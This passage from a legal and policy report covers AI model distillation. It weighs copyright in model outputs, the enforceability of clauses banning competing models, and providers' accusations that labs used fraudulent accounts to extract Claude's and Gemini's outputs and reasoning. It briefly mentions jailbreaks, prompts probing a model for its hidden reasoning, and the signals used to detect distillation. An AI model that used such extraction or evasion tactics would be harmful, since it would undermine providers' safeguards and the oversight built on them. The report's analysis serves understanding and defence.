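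Commentators disagree about how far the ruling goes. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) argues that the case's fair use analysis should worry generative AI defendants. He was writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights-holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies copyright when an idea can take only a few forms. That criticism also bears on refusals, since there are a limited number of ways to decline a request politely. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, listed three differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: Ross's tool was not generative, the headnotes were relatively uncreative, and Ross competed with Westlaw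 more directly.

Two trial court rulings from San Francisco favour model developers. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had copied to train Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use and compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write well. He did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books, and the company settled those claims for $1.5 billion before any appeals court had reviewed his ruling on training.

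Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also sided with the AI company in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but largely because the thirteen authors had presented too little evidence that Meta's Llama models hurt the market for their books. He rejected Alsup's schoolchildren comparison. He thought training on protected books without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing works. A claim that Meta had distributed books while downloading them through file-sharing continued after the ruling.

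A distiller could cite Alsup to argue that a student model learns patterns from answers and does not republish them. But a commercial chatbot trained on Claude's answers does the same job for the same customers as Claude, so it resembles Ross more than it resembles a model trained on novels. Chhabria's reasoning would also hurt the distiller, because Anthropic sells answers and could try to show which customers had left. A harm classifier is in a much better position, since nobody would buy it in place of a chatbot.

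The San Francisco rulings help dataset publishers less than they help model trainers, because both judges approved copying that happened inside a company. A group that posts 10,000 answers online distributes them word for word. If anyone held rights in those answers, the group would need its own justification, such as research or criticism.

### Plaintiff in one case, defendant in another

Variant sees a tactical problem for Anthropic in suing a distiller for copyright infringement. To defeat a fair use defense, Anthropic would have to argue that training a model on someone else's text, without permission, to build a competing product is not transformative. It argued nearly the opposite in *Bartz*, and authors in a later lawsuit could use the new argument against it. OpenAI, which authors and newspapers are suing over training data, has the same problem.

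A provider could reconcile the two positions by saying that a chatbot is a different product from a novel, while a copy of Claude is the same product as Claude. The Ross rulings support a distinction of this sort. But relying on it is risky, because a newspaper can reply that its readers now get their news from chatbots, so the chatbot competes with it too. The more broadly a provider defines competition to catch distillers, the more of its own training it puts in doubt. A company facing claims over millions of books has much more to lose from a broad definition than it could gain from a suit over outputs.

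A provider that sues for copyright infringement after a customer breaks the competing-model clause may also lose because courts can refuse to enforce a copyright that its owner has misused to suppress competition. In the leading case, *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a software licence had barred the customer from developing competing software for 99 years. A provider that sues for breach of contract instead faces other obstacles, including preemption.

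### Other people's text in an answer

A model sometimes reproduces a passage from its training data. The original writer's copyright still applies to that passage, even if the provider has assigned its rights in the output to the user and even though a machine cannot be an author. This is the clearest copyright risk for someone who publishes outputs.

The risk that a model's output copies someone else's protected text is usually small. Henderson and Lemley cite an early study of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, which found about one recited passage for every ten weeks that a person used it. Rates are higher for some well-known texts. Ordinary refusals should contain almost no copied text, but red-teamers deliberately ask for song lyrics and book chapters to see whether the model will print them. A dataset of successful attacks of this type may consist largely of other people's work. Publishing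 it can infringe copyright even if the research group did not recognise the text, although the group could argue that a short excerpt in a safety study is fair use. A student model trained on the dataset might learn the passages and repeat them.

Providers have reacted badly to such tests. According to Henderson and Lemley, Midjourney's terms once threatened to pursue users who knowingly infringed someone's rights and cost the company money, while researchers were testing whether its models infringed others' rights. Midjourney removed the threat after researchers complained that it discouraged their work.

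### The United Kingdom, the European Union and China

Copyright is territorial, so the same file can be free to copy in one country and restricted in another.

British law has an explicit rule for works without a human author. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats as the author "the person by whom the arrangements necessary for the creation" were made, and protection lasts 50 years. For a refusal, that person could be the customer, who wrote the prompt and paid for the answer, or the provider, who built the model. The nearest precedent points towards the provider. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), the High Court held that the author of the images in a video game was the person who devised the game, and that a player's choices contributed nothing artistic. A chatbot user arguably contributes more than a player does. If a British court picked the provider,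 the provider would have a copyright to assign, so the words "if any" and Anthropic's condition would matter.

Section 9(3) may no longer protect much. British courts now ask whether a work reflects its author's own intellectual creation, which is hard to apply to a work that by definition has no human author. In December 2024 the government began consulting on whether to abolish the rule.

EU copyright law uses the same test of intellectual creation, so a purely model-written refusal probably has no copyright there either. But the Database Directive of 1996 gives the maker of a database a separate right, lasting 15 years, if the maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting its contents, whether or not creativity was involved. The maker can stop others from extracting a substantial part, even when each entry on its own is free to copy.

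The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004) that money spent finding and checking existing data counts towards qualifying for the EU's database right, but money spent creating data does not. Prompting a model 10,000 times looks like creating data. A group that gathers refusals from forty published datasets and pays people to verify them has a stronger claim. Only makers based in the EU can hold the right, so a university in Amsterdam could have it but one in Boston could not. Even where the right applies, a 2019 directive lets research organisations mine databases to which they have lawful access, and lets others do so unless the maker has opted out. Britain kept a similar right after it left the EU.

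Chinese courts have been the most willing to find an author for AI-generated work. In 2019, a Shenzhen court protected a stock-market report generated by Tencent's Dreamwriter software, and treated Tencent as the owner because its staff had chosen the data, templates and triggers. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court protected a portrait made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. It held that the author was the user rather than the model's developers, because he had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings. The court awarded 500 yuan (about $70) in damages.

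Other Chinese judges have been stricter. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused protection for AI-generated pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair, partly because the user could not show how individual choices had led to the result. Chinese trial rulings do not bind other courts, so later judges could follow either approach. A red-teamer who reworked one prompt many times and kept a record would have some chance of owning the answer under *Li v. Liu*, but a judge could credit very little of the output to a person if a script had sent 10,000 prompts from a template.

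## Whether a ban on training can be enforced in court

By June 2025, no company had gone to court to enforce its AI model's terms of use. Henderson and Lemley found account suspensions, but no claims for money or requests for an injunction (a court order to stop). Variant, whose analysis covers events up to August 2026, still treats a distillation suit as hypothetical. No judge seems to have ruled on a competing-model clause, so the closest guidance comes from cases about scraping, the automated copying of websites.

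Different laws apply to obtaining a model's outputs and to training another model on them. A university group that pays for its API calls has obtained the outputs properly, whatever it does with them afterwards, whereas a lab that signs up under false names has done something wrong before any training starts.

A provider's main legal claim against the training itself is breach of contract, because model outputs probably have no copyright. The provider has to show that the customer agreed to the terms, that the defendant is that customer, that federal copyright law does not preempt the claim, and that the breach caused a loss. The clause banning training must also comply with competition law.

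### Agreement

Most US courts enforce online terms if the site gives reasonable notice of them, and an easily visible link is usually enough. Anthropic goes further by requiring people to accept its terms when they create an account. According to Variant, courts routinely enforce such agreements.

The exceptions are mostly people who never had to sign up. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a company had scraped public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in, and the judge held that Meta's terms did not cover this. OpenAI offered a version of ChatGPT without a login in October 2024, so someone who collected its answers could have tried the same argument. People also re-upload open-weight models with the licence altered or missing, and whoever downloads such a copy may not have agreed to any terms. But an API customer has an account and a payment record, so it will rarely win by arguing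 that it never agreed to the terms.

### Preemption

Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, while copyright is federal. Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, a state-law claim if the material is of a kind that copyright deals with and the claim asserts a right equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as control over copying. A claim survives if the plaintiff has to prove an extra element that makes it different in nature from a copyright claim.

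Text without copyright can still fall within copyright's subject matter. Congress left facts and ideas free for everyone to use, and states would undo that choice if they let companies restrict them by contract. No court has decided whether the same is true of machine-written text, though Henderson and Lemley expect that it is. A provider could rely on *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group* (2004), where the Eleventh Circuit held that ideas fall outside copyright's subject matter, so the Copyright Act did not preempt a claim over them. Henderson and Lemley think this contradicts the statute and hope that judges will ignore it.

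The federal appeals courts disagree about whether a contract claim is equivalent to copyright. The provider's best precedent is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD had compiled telephone listings and sold them on CD-ROM, with a cheap version for non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheap version and resold the listings online. Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit assumed that the listings had no copyright and enforced the licence anyway. He reasoned that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright, because it binds only the people who make it, while copyright binds everyone. Somebody who found the disc on the street, for example, would not have to obey the licence.

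*ML Genius v. Google* (2022) reached the opposite result. Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, and Google displayed some of the transcriptions in its search results after getting them through an intermediary. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it could not sue for copyright infringement and instead sued for breach of its terms of service. The Second Circuit, in New York, held that the Copyright Act preempted the claim because Genius was trying to control copying. Henderson and Lemley consider this almost exactly the situation of a provider suing a distiller. However, the court issued the decision as a summary order, which does not bind later panels.

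Anthropic and OpenAI are headquartered in San Francisco, so the Ninth Circuit's view probably matters most to them. Henderson and Lemley think the Ninth Circuit may reject *ProCD*. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We’ve Been Waiting For*, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, the law professor Guy Rub reads the court's decisions as tending to follow *ProCD*.

Rub was commenting on *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found another way to preempt such claims. X Corp., which runs the social network X, had sued Bright Data for scraping public posts and selling them. Judge William Alsup, who later decided *Bartz v. Anthropic*, asked whether enforcing X's terms would obstruct what Congress wanted copyright law to do. Lawyers call this conflict preemption.

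Alsup decided that it would, because users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence, yet X was claiming an owner's right to keep others out. X's terms would also have removed the fair use defence for anyone they covered and restricted material that Congress left free to use, such as user names and likes. Alsup said he was not concerned with "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". The law firm Skadden (2024) called the ruling arguably a significant departure from many years of case law. The case settled in June 2025, before an appeals court could review the ruling.

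### The case against the clauses, and the reply

Henderson and Lemley argue that competing-model clauses have every fault Alsup found in X's terms. The provider gets control over text that nobody owns. It tells customers that they own their outputs, then restricts them as an owner would. It also denies its competitors the fair use defence that it relies on for its own training. Henderson and Lemley expect these clauses to fare worst of all the restrictions in providers' terms. A ban on using a model to impersonate people is more likely to be enforced, because it protects something other than control over copying. They accept that some terms may be enforceable against a customer who really agreed to them, especially in the Seventh Circuit.

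The best reply is that a competing-model clause restricts much less than copyright does. OpenAI's customers may copy an answer, sell it or post it online, but they may not use it to build a rival model. Copyright gives an owner control over copying, adapting, distributing, performing and displaying a work, but no general right to stop people from learning from it or competing with its owner. Genius was trying to stop the copying itself. Henderson and Lemley would answer that a distiller has to copy the outputs to train on them, and that the student model is a product made from them.

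Payment also helps the provider, because an API customer pays for a service, whereas Genius and X wanted to control people who read free public pages. Even the stricter circuits are less willing to preempt a contract that contains a promise to pay. This helps only partly, because a distiller has usually paid and the provider would be suing over a different promise. Variant also cites Rub's 2017 review of four decades of decisions, which found that most of the contracts litigated since *ProCD* were commercially reasonable and posed no real threat to copyright policy.

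A company that signs up for an API, trains a rival chatbot on the answers and is sued in Chicago should therefore expect its preemption defense to fail. It would have a better chance in San Francisco, though probably still less than even. Henderson and Lemley's argument is strongest in New York, and against consumer terms that millions of people accept without reading.

### Reddit's case against Anthropic

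Anthropic is itself defending a suit over another company's terms. Reddit sued it in a California state court in June 2025 for scraping posts to train Claude. The claims, all under state law, were breach of Reddit's user agreement, unjust enrichment, trespass, interference with Reddit's contracts with users, and unfair competition.

Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July, arguing in its notice that these were really copyright claims, not "qualitatively different from rights protected by copyright" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shifts Reddit's AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court*, 2025).

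On 30 March 2026 a federal court sent Reddit's case against Anthropic back to state court. Judge Trina Thompson accepted that copyright law covers material like Reddit's, but she found that every claim had an element beyond copyright infringement. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that she pointed to "contractual restrictions on the method and purpose of access", strain on Reddit's servers, privacy promises to users, and alleged false statements by Anthropic. *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (Loeb & Loeb, 2026) gives an example of such a statement. Anthropic had said publicly that it honours robots.txt, a file that tells bots which pages to avoid, but Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots ignored the file.

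Thompson decided only which court should hear the case. Federal judges resolve doubts against moving a case out of state court. Her statements about the facts rest on Reddit's allegations, including her statement that the user agreement binds Anthropic. Anthropic's lawyer described the contract at the hearing as "an allegation of a bargain". The company has since raised preemption again in the state court, this time as a defence.

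The ruling still helps providers, because Thompson counted a restriction on the *purpose* of access as something that copyright does not already cover. Anthropic's competing-model clause for business customers also restricts purpose, so by her reasoning a claim under it would probably survive. But much of what she relied on concerned how Anthropic's bots gained access, and a paying API customer doesn't bypass anything.

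If Anthropic sued a distiller, it would have to argue that its own terms differ in kind from copyright, after telling two courts that Reddit's do not. Variant sees this as a problem of credibility and not a legal bar, because judicial estoppel, which stops litigants from contradicting themselves, generally applies only if the earlier position won. If the state court accepts Anthropic's preemption defence, distillers can cite the decision against Anthropic. If the court rejects the defence, Anthropic is more exposed to Reddit's claims, but its own terms look more enforceable.

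### Privity and loss

Under the rule of privity, a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Courts have sometimes enforced terms that are included with software and shown on screen to each new user. A text file of refusals cannot display terms this way, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that a provider could attach conditions to text it does not own.

The provider can still pursue the customer who passed the outputs on, if doing so broke the terms. Henderson and Lemley think it often would not, because most providers let customers share outputs. Anthropic has stronger grounds because its terms ban supporting third parties. A third party that commissions the outputs is also in a weaker position than one that finds them, because the provider could argue that the third party acted together with the customer or induced the breach.

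The provider also has to prove a loss. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper* quotes Judge Alsup on California law: "a breach of contract without damage is not actionable". Alsup found X's complaints of strained servers and a damaged reputation too vague. X's clearer losses came from the copying and sale of posts, but he had held that copyright law preempted claims over that conduct.

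A provider would have similar difficulty proving damages, because the distiller has paid for every answer. It would have to show that customers left for the student model because of what the student learned from the provider's outputs, not from its other training data. Even with that proof, Anthropic's commercial terms exclude lost profits. The provider could seek an injunction without calculating its losses, but an injunction would come too late if the student's weights were already public.

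### Competition law and public policy

Companies can generally refuse to sell to a rival, but selling to everyone on condition that no buyer competes is more suspect. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), the plaintiffs alleged that LinkedIn gave other companies access to its API only if they promised not to build competing products. A federal judge in California let the monopoly claims proceed but remarked that the actual agreements might not contain such a promise.

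A distiller that tried this would probably have to show that the clause harms competition in the market as a whole, since California courts weigh the harms and benefits of restraints between businesses case by case. That looks difficult while several companies sell frontier models and others give theirs away. Henderson and Lemley consider the clauses anticompetitive on their face, but that argument seems more useful in support of preemption than as a separate defence.

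Another policy argument relies on trade secret law, which lets people take apart a product they acquired fairly to learn how it works. A distiller could argue that studying a model's answers is the same thing. Henderson and Lemley are unsure whether distillation counts as reverse engineering, and most courts enforce contracts that forbid reverse engineering anyway, as the Federal Circuit did in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003). The main exception is *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), in which the Fifth Circuit refused to enforce a ban on decompiling software.

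European law could suit providers better. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison site had taken flight data from Ryanair's website against its terms. The EU's Court of Justice held that the Database Directive protects users' freedoms only for databases that it covers. The owner of any other database may restrict its use by contract, subject to national law. By analogy, if model outputs carry no copyright or database right, the Directive would not stop a provider from banning training on them. Henderson and Lemley, by contrast, treat the lack of such rights as a reason not to enforce the ban.

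### How the distiller got the outputs

Providers' terms also regulate access. Anthropic's consumer terms require correct account details and prohibit customers from sharing credentials or bypassing protective measures, and its commercial terms prohibit reselling the service without approval. These clauses survive preemption more easily than a ban on training because they concern conduct rather than copying. The provider still has to prove that the improper access itself caused a loss, so it would probably bring other claims as well.

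The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the US anti-hacking law, and victims can sue under it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database had not violated the CFAA, because he was allowed to use the database, even if not for that purpose. A customer with a valid account who trains a model that the terms forbid is in the same position.

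Henderson and Lemley apply similar reasoning to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They think calling this hacking is a stretch, which should reassure red-teamers.

A customer whose access the provider has revoked is in a different position, because courts in scraping cases have accepted that returning after a ban, including through false accounts, can be access without authorisation. The plaintiff must also show at least $5,000 in loss. Some courts count the cost of investigating the intrusion, while others require harm to the computer systems.

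A distiller that works through other people's accounts has a newer defence. Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon's site for its users, but the Ninth Circuit overturned it on 4 August 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports the judges' reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) reports that the case went back to the trial court.

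A company that pays Claude users to install a browser plugin and pass on their conversations could argue that the users, not the company, accessed Claude. That argument would be much weaker for a company that runs the accounts itself.

The federal trade secret statute forbids acquiring a secret by "improper means", a term that includes misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a bot collected millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The Eleventh Circuit held that this could be improper means even though anyone could look up any single quote.

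The scraping in *Compulife* resembles distillation, but the bot copied an existing database of quotes piece by piece. A provider's secrets are its weights and training methods, which the distiller never sees. The provider would have to argue that millions of answers are equivalent to those secrets, and no court has accepted this. A provider might have a stronger claim if a distiller extracted hidden reasoning traces. *OpenEvidence v. Doximity*, filed in Massachusetts in 2025, may test a related point. OpenEvidence alleges that a competitor used false medical credentials to extract the hidden instructions of its AI system.

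**Technical locks.** The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. In 2026 a federal court let Reddit sue the scraping company SerpApi and the AI company Perplexity for evading Google's bot detection (Loeb & Loeb, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, 2026). The court held that a system can control access even if it lets human visitors through, and that a plaintiff doesn't have to own the copyright to sue.

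A circumvention claim over model outputs would probably fail at an earlier step, because the safeguards don't protect a copyrighted work. Reddit only had to make it plausible that some of the copied snippets, which people had written, were creative enough for copyright. A provider could argue that its safeguards protect copyrighted books stored in the model, but that would concede what authors suing AI companies allege. The U.S. Copyright Office has also taken the view that getting past a model's safety guardrails is not circumvention.

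False accounts would be a weak basis for this claim in any case. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a competitor entered a database with a password issued to someone else, and the court held that it had bypassed permission but not a technical measure.

An **unjust enrichment** claim seeks to recover a benefit that the defendant gained unfairly at the plaintiff's expense. Copyright law preempts the claim when the only unfairness is copying, as a judge held in 2023 for authors' claims against Meta. Thompson let Reddit's claim against Anthropic stand because Reddit also alleged bypassed safeguards and false statements. The court in the SerpApi case held that the same type of claim was preempted because evading bot detection did not supply the extra element needed to avoid preemption, so providers cannot be sure that their own claims would survive.

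Interfering with somebody's servers can be a trespass to chattels, meaning movable property. The California Supreme Court limited this claim in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), where a former employee had sent mass emails to Intel's staff. Intel lost because the emails distracted people but did not damage or disrupt the computers. A distiller who pays for API calls uses capacity that the provider has put up for sale, and even a large campaign may not slow the servers.

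False accounts and evaded bans strengthen several of the provider's claims. The lie is an extra element that copyright claims do not require, and it may count as misrepresentation under trade secret law. The ban ends the authorisation on which the decision in *Van Buren* depended. Finding and closing the accounts also creates costs that the provider can prove in court. X had none of these advantages. According to a later order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Bright Data had collected only public data, so it had no need to create false accounts or misrepresent itself, which undercut X's fraud claims.

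### Three cases

Suppose a provider bans a competing lab, which then opens 2,000 accounts under invented names, collects five million answers and trains a chatbot on them. The contract still binds the lab despite the false names, because it clicked to accept the terms. The provider should win on breach of the access terms and has a good claim under the CFAA if it can document more than $5,000 in costs. The claim over training is less certain but probably survives in California. A trade secret claim is unlikely to succeed.

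The damages might cover the cost of the investigation but fall far short of the value of what the student model learned, so an injunction would matter more. All this assumes that US courts can reach the defendant. Variant calls Anthropic's claims against the Chinese labs it has accused "a right without a remedy", because Anthropic could win a judgment but rarely enforce one.

Suppose a university group spends $500 on Claude through the API and publishes 10,000 refusals with a paper. The group used a valid account, so claims about access would not apply. Publishing the refusals is not training, so the provider could rely only on the ban on supporting prohibited training by others. That claim is weak unless the group also encourages people to build a chatbot with the data.

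The group would break the terms by fine-tuning a chat model on the refusals and releasing the model. Anthropic's commercial terms choose California law for customers outside Europe, and a court there would more likely than not enforce the clause. But Anthropic would struggle to prove any loss, and its terms would cap the damages at about $500. The group's practical risk is losing its account, which could disrupt the rest of the department's work if others depend on the account. If a doctoral student accepted the terms on a personal account, the terms bind the student. Whether they also bind the university depends on whether the student had authority to sign for it.

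Finally, suppose a startup that has never dealt with the provider downloads the group's file and trains a commercial chatbot on it. The provider would very probably lose a suit against the startup. The startup made no promise to the provider and did not access its servers, and the provider probably has no copyright in the text. Easterbrook's reasoning in *ProCD* helps the provider against its own customer, but it favours the startup, which is like someone who found the disc on the street and so is not bound by the licence. Knowing that Claude wrote the refusals would not change the result, because downloading a public file does not cause anyone to break a promise.

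The startup's position is weaker if it paid the group to collect the refusals or if, like many developers, it has its own account with the provider. OpenAI's terms define output as what a customer receives in response to its own input, so text from another customer's account probably falls outside the clause. Anthropic's Usage Policy refers to outputs in general, so a court might read it more broadly.

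### Reasons not to sue

A provider has its strongest case against a lab that used false accounts, but such labs are often in countries where a US judgment is hard to enforce. Most of the defendants a provider could easily sue have caused no measurable loss.

A provider might also avoid suing even if it expected to win. AI companies scrape websites whose terms forbid it, so a ruling that such terms are enforceable could harm them more than distillation does. Henderson and Lemley suspect that this is why Google has not sued the companies reported to have scraped YouTube. If a provider sued and lost, other customers would know that the clause is unenforceable. While nobody sues, the clause may still deter cautious customers, such as universities with legal departments.

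Variant expects the companies to sell more through negotiated contracts with businesses. Courts are less likely to find those contracts preempted, and the companies can require each buyer to impose the same restrictions on its own customers.

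## How providers detect distillation and what they do about it

Providers have responded to suspected distillation with account bans, technical obstacles and public accusations, but not with lawsuits. The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and they keep their logs private, so outsiders can judge their reasoning but not check the evidence behind it.

### OpenAI's claims about DeepSeek

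Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, was the first to suspect DeepSeek. In 2024 its security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it said had cost little to train. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft soon claimed DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on ChatGPT.

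Some of the public evidence came from V3, the model that DeepSeek developed into R1, which often identified itself as ChatGPT. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), testimony to a House committee on behalf of a conservative think tank, treats this as a sign of large-scale distillation. It is weak evidence, because the web already contained a great deal of ChatGPT's writing, and a model trained on scraped pages could pick up the name without anyone at DeepSeek sending OpenAI a prompt. Mahmood also thinks DeepSeek's researchers probably needed only a few accounts and a few thousand examples at that stage.

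On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House committee on China a memo alleging that DeepSeek was still distilling its models. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI's internal review had linked accounts to DeepSeek employees, who had also written code to collect outputs automatically. OpenAI traced most distillation to China and some to Russia. It acknowledged that distillation had continued despite its attempts to stop users who broke its terms.

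According to Mahmood, OpenAI also said that the distillers were using its models to filter training data and replace human raters. Safety researchers use frontier models for both tasks. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reports that DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

### Google's unnamed distillers

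Google published its own account on the same day but named no company. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to get Gemini to reveal its full reasoning. The prompts covered many kinds of task in languages other than English, so Google inferred that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in those languages. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

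Google did not name anyone it accused, so no one had reason to reply. It attributed distillation attempts to "researchers and private sector companies globally", a broader and less political group of suspects than OpenAI's, and had seen no direct attacks on its models by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks. Google also calls distillation intellectual property theft, though it probably holds no copyright in its models' outputs.

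### Anthropic's disclosures

Eleven days later Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of sending Claude over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the accounts would have broken its regional rules as well as its ban on using Claude to build competing models.

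Anthropic gave more detail than OpenAI or Google about how it identified those responsible. It compared IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It linked the third campaign to MiniMax partly by comparing the campaign's timing with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, nearly half of the traffic switched to it within 24 hours.

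Anthropic had cut off the access points it knew of but announced no lawsuits. Many commentators were unsympathetic. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes people pointing to the company's own settlement with authors over pirated books. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, accused Anthropic of stealing training data "at massive scale".

In a letter of 10 June to two US senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports this from a copy of the letter seen by Reuters. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters or to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

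In the Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data sources. In April a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson had called similar claims by the White House "groundless". Neither Tian nor the spokesperson addressed the evidence about particular accounts.

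In September Anthropic accused seven companies, including SenseTime. The table gives the figures from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Trained its Qwen models on Claude's reasoning and used Claude in its own AI research |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Passed customers' requests to Claude, showed them the answers and saved some for training |
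| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Did the same with customers who used certain coding tools |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Had Claude clean up reasoning traces, grade answers and filter training data |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Replayed its own customers' conversations to Claude to make training data |
| SenseTime | not stated | not stated | Bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude |
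| MiniMax | not stated | not stated | Ran a service reselling access to US models, apparently to collect the conversations |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together. The June figure averages about 640,000 exchanges a day and the September figure about 1.6 million, with a peak of nearly 3 million. Anthropic may have become better at finding the traffic, so the increase does not necessarily mean that Alibaba copied more.

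Anthropic has "high confidence" in these attributions but explains them less fully than it did in February. It may have had better evidence, though, because it says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic's logs would contain the training code, which is much stronger evidence than a suspicious volume of prompts. Anthropic did not publish that code, and its report contains no replies from the accused companies.

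If Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot and DeepSeek are right, some answers sold as Kimi's or DeepSeek's came from Claude, and Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests to Claude in one ten-day period. A research group that tested Kimi then and published the transcripts may have attributed Claude's refusals to Kimi and drawn wrong conclusions about how safe Kimi was.

### ByteDance and the American companies

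ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is not among the companies that Anthropic has accused. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told its AI researchers in 2023 not to distil rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (Stan, 2026) cites the news site The Information for this and notes that several smaller Chinese developers have since overtaken ByteDance's models. The evidence for the ban comes from press reports. The ban predates the American threats of sanctions, so fear of sanctions cannot explain it.

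American companies also distil each other's models. During the trial between Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk answered that AI companies generally do this to one another and, when pressed, said "Partly." Interconnects' *The distillation panic* quotes the exchange and describes xAI as probably the largest company willing to do this. xAI forbids its customers to distil Grok.

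Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025. Wired reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and was comparing it with its own models on coding, writing and safety prompts. Anthropic said that OpenAI's engineers had also used its coding assistant, in breach of its terms. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' models was standard industry practice.

Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The dispute was about building a competing product, and Anthropic did not need to show that anyone had trained on Claude's answers. Its exception for safety tests is informal, though, and Anthropic made it for a rival large enough to attract press coverage, so a small research group cannot rely on it as a term of its own contract.

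### What counts as suspicious

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by a Washington think tank, sorts the available evidence into four kinds:

- what the prompts ask for, such as reasoning traces or grades for other models' answers
- who is asking, including the account's age, email address and payment method
- where the request comes from
- how the account behaves over time, including its volume of requests and how quickly it moves to a new model

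Providers can rarely detect distillation from a single request. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which an ordinary customer might well send. Tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is building a training set. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic noticed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

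Safety research can look like distillation. A group that wants 10,000 refusals may send 10,000 risky prompts built from one template, and another that uses Claude as a judge may send the same grading instructions all week. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an AI safety industry body, says that every method it lists also has harmless uses, which makes detection difficult. However, a university group usually uses its real name and one institutional account, and sends far fewer prompts than a distillation campaign. The smallest campaign for which Anthropic gave a figure was fifteen times the size of the 10,000-refusal dataset.

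Providers also cannot see all use of their models. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon receives the request and promises not to share inputs and outputs with the model's developer. CNAS regards this as an obstacle to detection, but the promise also protects hospitals and universities that chose the service because their data were confidential.

### Bans, identity checks and altered outputs

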